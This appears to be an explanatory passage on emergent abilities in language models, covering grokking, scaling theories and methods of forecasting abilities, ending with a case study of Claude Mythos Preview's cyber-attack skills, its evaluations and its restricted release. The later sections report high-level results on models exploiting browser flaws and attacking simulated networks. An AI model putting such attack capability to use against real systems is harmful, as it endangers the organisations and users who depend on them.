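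Grokking also occurs outside such tasks and can be prevented within them. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tables. They trace it to the size of a network's parameters. A network with very large parameters can fit its training data perfectly, but it does best on new data when its parameters are neither too large nor too small. If they start too large, the network may memorise quickly and take much longer to reach the right range. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, one of the simplest statistical methods, so a long delay followed by sudden success doesn't require a mechanism as complex as a circuit for rotations.

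None of these experiments tested whether language models acquire abilities in this way as developers make them larger.

### Changes hidden in a smooth loss

If a language model learns many things suddenly but at different times, its average loss can still fall smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, used two ways of dividing the loss to look for these sudden changes.

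First, they followed the loss on individual tokens instead of the average. Second, they split each training step into movements along separate directions, as one might split a diagonal walk into so many metres north and so many east. For a token x and a direction b, the change in loss is approximately

(slope of x's loss along b) × (movement along b) + a correction for curvature.

They then grouped tokens whose loss changed at the same time and along the same direction. Such tokens probably depend on the same newly learned skill.

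They tried this on a model with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by ordinary loss separated the digit positions but didn't isolate the sums that require carrying a 1; in the best group, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry. When the researchers also separated the directions, they found a group in which 97% did. About 36% of the new groups changed suddenly after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

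A 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia gave similar results. Some groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

These results show that a smooth average doesn't rule out sudden changes inside the model, but they aren't evidence of sudden gains in performance. In many cases the total loss on the grouped tokens was smooth, and only the part from one direction changed abruptly. Other directions could have offset the change, so a user who tested the model on carrying might have seen steady improvement. The researchers also chose the final labels for the English groups by hand, and both models are tiny. The method is hard to apply to a large model because it needs frequent snapshots and a lot of computation.

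### Many sudden skills and a smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory in 2023 that connects sudden learning with smooth scaling laws. Their quantisation model makes several assumptions:

- Predicting text requires many separate skills, and a model either has a skill or lacks it.
- Models learn the most frequently used skills first.
- The frequency of use follows a power law, so that the k-th most common skill is used in proportion to 1/k^(1+α).
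- Every skill takes up about the same number of parameters.

A model with N parameters then has room for a number of skills proportional to N. The remaining loss comes from the skills it hasn't learned, and it falls approximately in proportion to N^(−α), the same form as the scaling law for language models.

Here is an invented example with α = 1. Each skill takes a million parameters, and a missing skill adds 1 to the loss whenever the text calls for it. The loss is then the share of the text that calls for a missing skill:

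| Parameters | Skills learned | Average loss | A task that needs only skill 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0.39 | Fails |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.058 | Fails |
| 100 million | 100 | 0.0060 | Succeeds |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.00061 | Succeeds |

From the second row on, each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss to about a tenth. When a model becomes large enough for skill 50, its loss falls by only about 2%, which would be hard to notice on the curve. But its score on the task goes from complete failure to complete success under any reasonable scoring rule. If the theory is right, some jumps are real and can't be predicted from the average loss.

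The power law in the loss comes directly from the theory's assumption that how often the text calls for each skill follows a power law. Other results in this section also conflict with the theory's simplest form. Zhao and colleagues found that whether a model succeeds can depend on the seed, whereas if models learned skills in a fixed order, two models of the same size with the same training data would have the same abilities. In Nanda's network, the circuit for addition grew gradually instead of appearing all at once. As Kangaslahti and colleagues point out, Michaud's team recognised that predicting a single token may draw on several skills. The loss on that token would then fall in several steps, or seem to fall gradually.

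### Combinations of skills

A second theory, from Arora and Goyal in 2023, does not require a sudden change in the model. It assumes that understanding a piece of text takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list. It also assumes that a model's mistakes on questions about the text are proportional to its excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor.

These assumptions imply that if the excess loss halves, the model should handle pairs of skills as well as it previously handled single ones. If the excess loss falls to a quarter of its original value, the same is true of groups of four. Under typical scaling laws, the excess loss roughly halves each time developers increase both the parameters and the data tenfold, so two such increases would make the model as reliable with groups of four skills as it had been with single skills.

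If we treat the skills as independent, the arithmetic is the same as for exact match on a long answer. When a model's success rate on each skill rises from 80% to 90%, its success rate on a task that needs four of them rises from about 41% to 66%. But here the steep rise comes from the task rather than the scoring rule. Giving credit for each skill would smooth the curve, but it would not measure whether the model can combine them.

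The theory also suggests why models can do tasks that nobody included in their training. A list of 1,000 skills has more than 8 trillion combinations of five, too many for a very large collection of text to cover well, so a model that handles most of them must handle some it never saw. The theory's weak point is its assumption that skills occur together at random. In real text, some combinations are common and others almost never occur, and a model may be much worse at the rare ones than its average suggests. The theory also relies on the scaling laws for the fact that larger models make fewer mistakes, and it doesn't explain how training gives a model any particular skill.

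## Forecasting and finding abilities before release

Developers have to plan a model's training and safeguards before they know what it will be able to do. They can forecast its abilities from smaller or older models and test it before release. Forecasting is of limited use for unspecified abilities, because someone first has to think of a task and write a test for it.

### Predicting GPT-4's coding score

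The best-known forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI wanted to predict how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. It trained smaller models in a similar way, using at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and measured their pass rates on each problem. It then fitted the curve

−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k),

where C is the computation used in training, and α and k are positive constants. The left side behaves like a loss and falls along a power law.

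In an invented example, the left side is 4.0 for a model trained with a hundred-thousandth of the final model's computation, 2.8 with a ten-thousandth and 2.0 with a thousandth. Each tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.7, so three more, which reach the final model's computation, would lower it from 2.0 to about 0.7. The typical pass rate would then be e^(−0.7), or about 50%, up from 2% for the smallest model.

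OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The formula doesn't work for a pass rate of zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. The forecast therefore covered how much an existing ability would improve, not whether a new one would appear. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model judges whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better, so a trend fitted to the earlier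 models would have wrongly predicted a decline.

### Counting very rare successes

To detect successes too rare for an ordinary test, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, let models try each question until they had one or two right answers, or had made about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is

r / K,

where r is the number of right answers and K the number of attempts. A model that first succeeds on attempt 20,000 has an estimated rate of 0.005%.

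They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. Putting the scaling law for loss into the exact-match formula gives an expected success rate of

exp(−c·N^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters. They fitted this curve to each question separately. For questions that the small models almost never solved, they also used the loss on the right answer.

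| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, models trained on code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Programming, models trained on code and text | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The first result, which the abstract highlights, is the best of the four and is probably partly due to luck. A simpler fit to the average score missed the same target by 9%. The predicted model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit. Training data grew with model size, so the predicted model used about 2.6 times the computation, compared with a thousand times in OpenAI's forecast.

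On five of eight tasks that asked models to continue deliberately unusual patterns, larger models improved faster than the formula allows. The other three were so hard that the smallest models never succeeded, which left too few data points to judge. Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of steps can't cause the acceleration seen on the five tasks if each step follows the formula. The easy steps improve first and the hardest one then limits overall performance, so progress slows.

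They suggest that a model may have two ways of doing a task, and that the one that starts out worse improves faster and eventually takes over. Anyone forecasting from small models would see only the way that starts out better. A curve based on this idea fits the results better, but it also has more adjustable numbers, and they describe their check of the explanation as superficial. They fitted the curve to existing results and did not predict any in advance.

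The method also takes a lot of computation on hard questions, and it doesn't suit multiple-choice tests. When guessing is right a quarter of the time, it hides the tiny improvements the method should detect.

### Fine-tuning small models to reveal a coming ability

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to forecast abilities that available models did not yet show. They found that fine-tuning on a task lowers how capable a model must be to perform above chance on it. More fine-tuning data lowers this threshold further, and the size of the shift follows a pattern.

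They started with saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, from different stages of its pretraining, and fine-tuned each on different amounts of data from the task. They described the results with the same kind of bent line that Du and colleagues fitted:

performance = A·max(E − L, 0) + B.

L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the line bends, and A and B set its slope and starting level. The bend depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

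E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c.

They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot test, which gave the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning. They compared this prediction with where performance actually began to rise in versions of the same model with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which they had left out of the fit.

The researchers could predict this point on MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems using models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. They needed models trained with about half the computation for common-sense questions and for judging whether sentences are grammatical. One forecast for the word problems failed even though another based on weaker models succeeded, which the researchers attributed to noise.

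They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. This is less strict than it sounds, because in their own calculation for Meta's LLaMA 2, a difference of 0.15 separates a 70-billion-parameter model from one with about 325 billion.

That calculation came from their most ambitious forecast, for APPS, a hard programming test. The largest LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that performance would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody can check this unless Meta trains a larger model on the same data.

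Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability that is already there. They warn that the method may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills. It requires training examples of the task, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

### Comparing public models

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead collected the scores of 77 base models that others had already released. The models came from 21 families, and the scores were from standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis summarises related scores as a few weighted combinations. Three such combinations accounted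 for about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%, and the other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three numbers, the prediction for a new task is

log[score / (1 − score)] = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃.

Within each model family, S₁ rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Some families get more ability from the same computation than others, but the equation lets researchers combine their data, which gives many more points on the curve. Some gains that had seemed sudden turned out to be smooth S-shaped rises that the researchers could predict from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, and found that programming ability mattered most to that performance.

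Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in advance so that they could be tested against later models. But because the equation predicts one score from others, a developer can use it to predict that a model with certain results on standard tests will probably do well on a new test, but not when such a model will exist. Training a model heavily on one skill can also break the usual relation between scores.

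### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests are difficult to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to the wrong answer options. A scaling law can predict the probability that a model gives to the right option, but whether the model picks that option also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones.

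Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. These are two of the ways in which it could divide the rest:

| Probabilities of the three wrong options | Result | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 | Right | 0.48 |
| 0.6, 0 and 0 | Wrong | 0.72 |

The researchers studied this effect in five model families and twelve tests. For each question, they measured how closely a score rose with training computation. On a test of science questions called ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the listed options. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

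Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem. A shift from one wrong option to another may change the result on one question but not on the next, so the shifts don't cancel out. Using the Brier score didn't restore predictability either. This qualifies the 2023 advice from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo to use continuous metrics, because a smooth score can still be unpredictable if it depends on something nobody has forecast.

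Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. This might be possible because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as computation increases. But for a given probability of the right option, the total probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude, and they did not show that such forecasts would work.

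### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at computer security. Writing for the company in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) said that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for these skills. They attributed the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

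Anthropic had given little public warning. A month earlier, it had written that its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. The table compares Opus 4.6 with Claude Mythos Preview on one of Anthropic's own tests and on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

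| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on known, already fixed browser flaws | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated network | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Simulated network completed from start to finish | 0 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes 250 attempts at the browser test, which would put the model's success rate at about 72%. Nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws. The institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the simulated network. It also reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

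The middle row of the table, which gives partial credit, shows a much smaller gain than the other rows. Opus 4.6 could already complete half the steps on average. Its two successful browser attacks were also a sign of an ability that repeated sampling could have detected and tracked.

### Where the cyber skills came from

A rival explanation is that Anthropic rewarded the model directly for such tasks during reinforcement learning. These tasks suit such training because a program can check whether an attack has succeeded, and there is plenty of software to practise on. Anthropic already had suitable environments from its safety tests. A very large gain in one skill is also typical of targeted training.

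Carlini and colleagues' statement counts against this, since they work for Anthropic and have access to its training records. But the statement could be literally true even if the company trained the model to find and fix bugs as part of ordinary programming. Security work relies heavily on the same skills, so training for programming overlaps with training for security.

The test results fit both accounts. Anthropic combined hundreds of tests into one index and found that its models' general ability improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period up to Mythos Preview as before. The estimate varies with where the company divided the two periods, and few tests were hard enough to measure the new model precisely. The company's account is supported by the fact that the cyber skills arrived alongside a broad improvement. Breaking into a network also requires many steps in a row, so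 a moderate improvement on each step can greatly increase the number of complete successes. But targeted training could have produced the same scores.

Anthropic describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material. It attributes the general gains to advances by its human researchers, but withholds the details. A list of the tasks it used in reinforcement learning would help a lot in determining whether the skills were unspecified. A comparison with a version trained without any security tasks would help even more. The skills were unspecified if the company's statement is accurate and complete, but outsiders can't check whether it is.

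### Seven months ahead of the trend

In 2023, Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". Mythos Preview's cyber skills are a smaller test of that claim. The closest thing to a public forecast of them is a trend line through earlier models' scores.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security tests into an index and fitted a straight line to scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The trend implied that models would reach Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026 rather than April. It correctly indicated that models were improving rapidly, but developers who had used it to schedule their safeguards would have been late.

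Most of the tests in the index measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so some of the increase may have come from people searching more. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the tools they had used before. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improves on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter.

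Progress slowed after that jump. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better on security tests. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.

### How the tests changed the release

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of the model's cyber skills, although the company's existing safety policy did not require this. A policy built around dangers that a company has already listed may have no rule for a new one found in testing.

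The company instead gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the partners would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before similar models became widely available. The company planned to develop safeguards that block dangerous outputs and try them first on a less capable model. In October 2026 it introduced three levels of access to its most capable models for security professionals.

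The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025, calls for developers to test their most capable models before release. It names four areas of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of human control, and outside groups tested Mythos Preview in all four. The code also calls for open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and emergent properties, because a fixed list of tests covers only what its writers thought of. Developers have to make a serious effort to draw out what a model can do, so that a weak test doesn't make it look safer than it is.

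### Why a failed test doesn't prove an ability absent

Mythos Preview at first failed to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. The AI Security Institute warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before reaching the part that the test was mainly about.

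The institute later reported that Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI distinguishes between an early version of the model, which some testers used, and a much stronger one that partners received in April. The April version produced the successful attempts. Testing an unfinished model can therefore underestimate the abilities of the version that users get.

A run of failures can also happen by chance. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail 10 attempts in a row about one time in 18. Scores also depend on how long a model is allowed to work. In the institute's tests, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have improved its scores.

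Testers sometimes miss an ability because they use a test that looks easier. In Anthropic's browser test, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better after the testers removed the two most promising flaws. Anthropic's researchers read a few of its attempts and suspect that it had recognised those flaws as the best candidates, failed to exploit them, and neglected others that it could have used. Testers can also make mistakes. Anthropic found that it had marked some correct solutions as wrong in another security test, and its system card reports oversights, discovered late, that could have led testers to underestimate the model.

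Snell and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can also bring out an ability that instructions and a few examples don't. To rule out an ability with any confidence, testers would have to try different instructions, tools, time limits and further training, and they could still miss the combination that works.

A success is easier to interpret because it proves that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, though these may be easier than real ones. The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results don't show whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.
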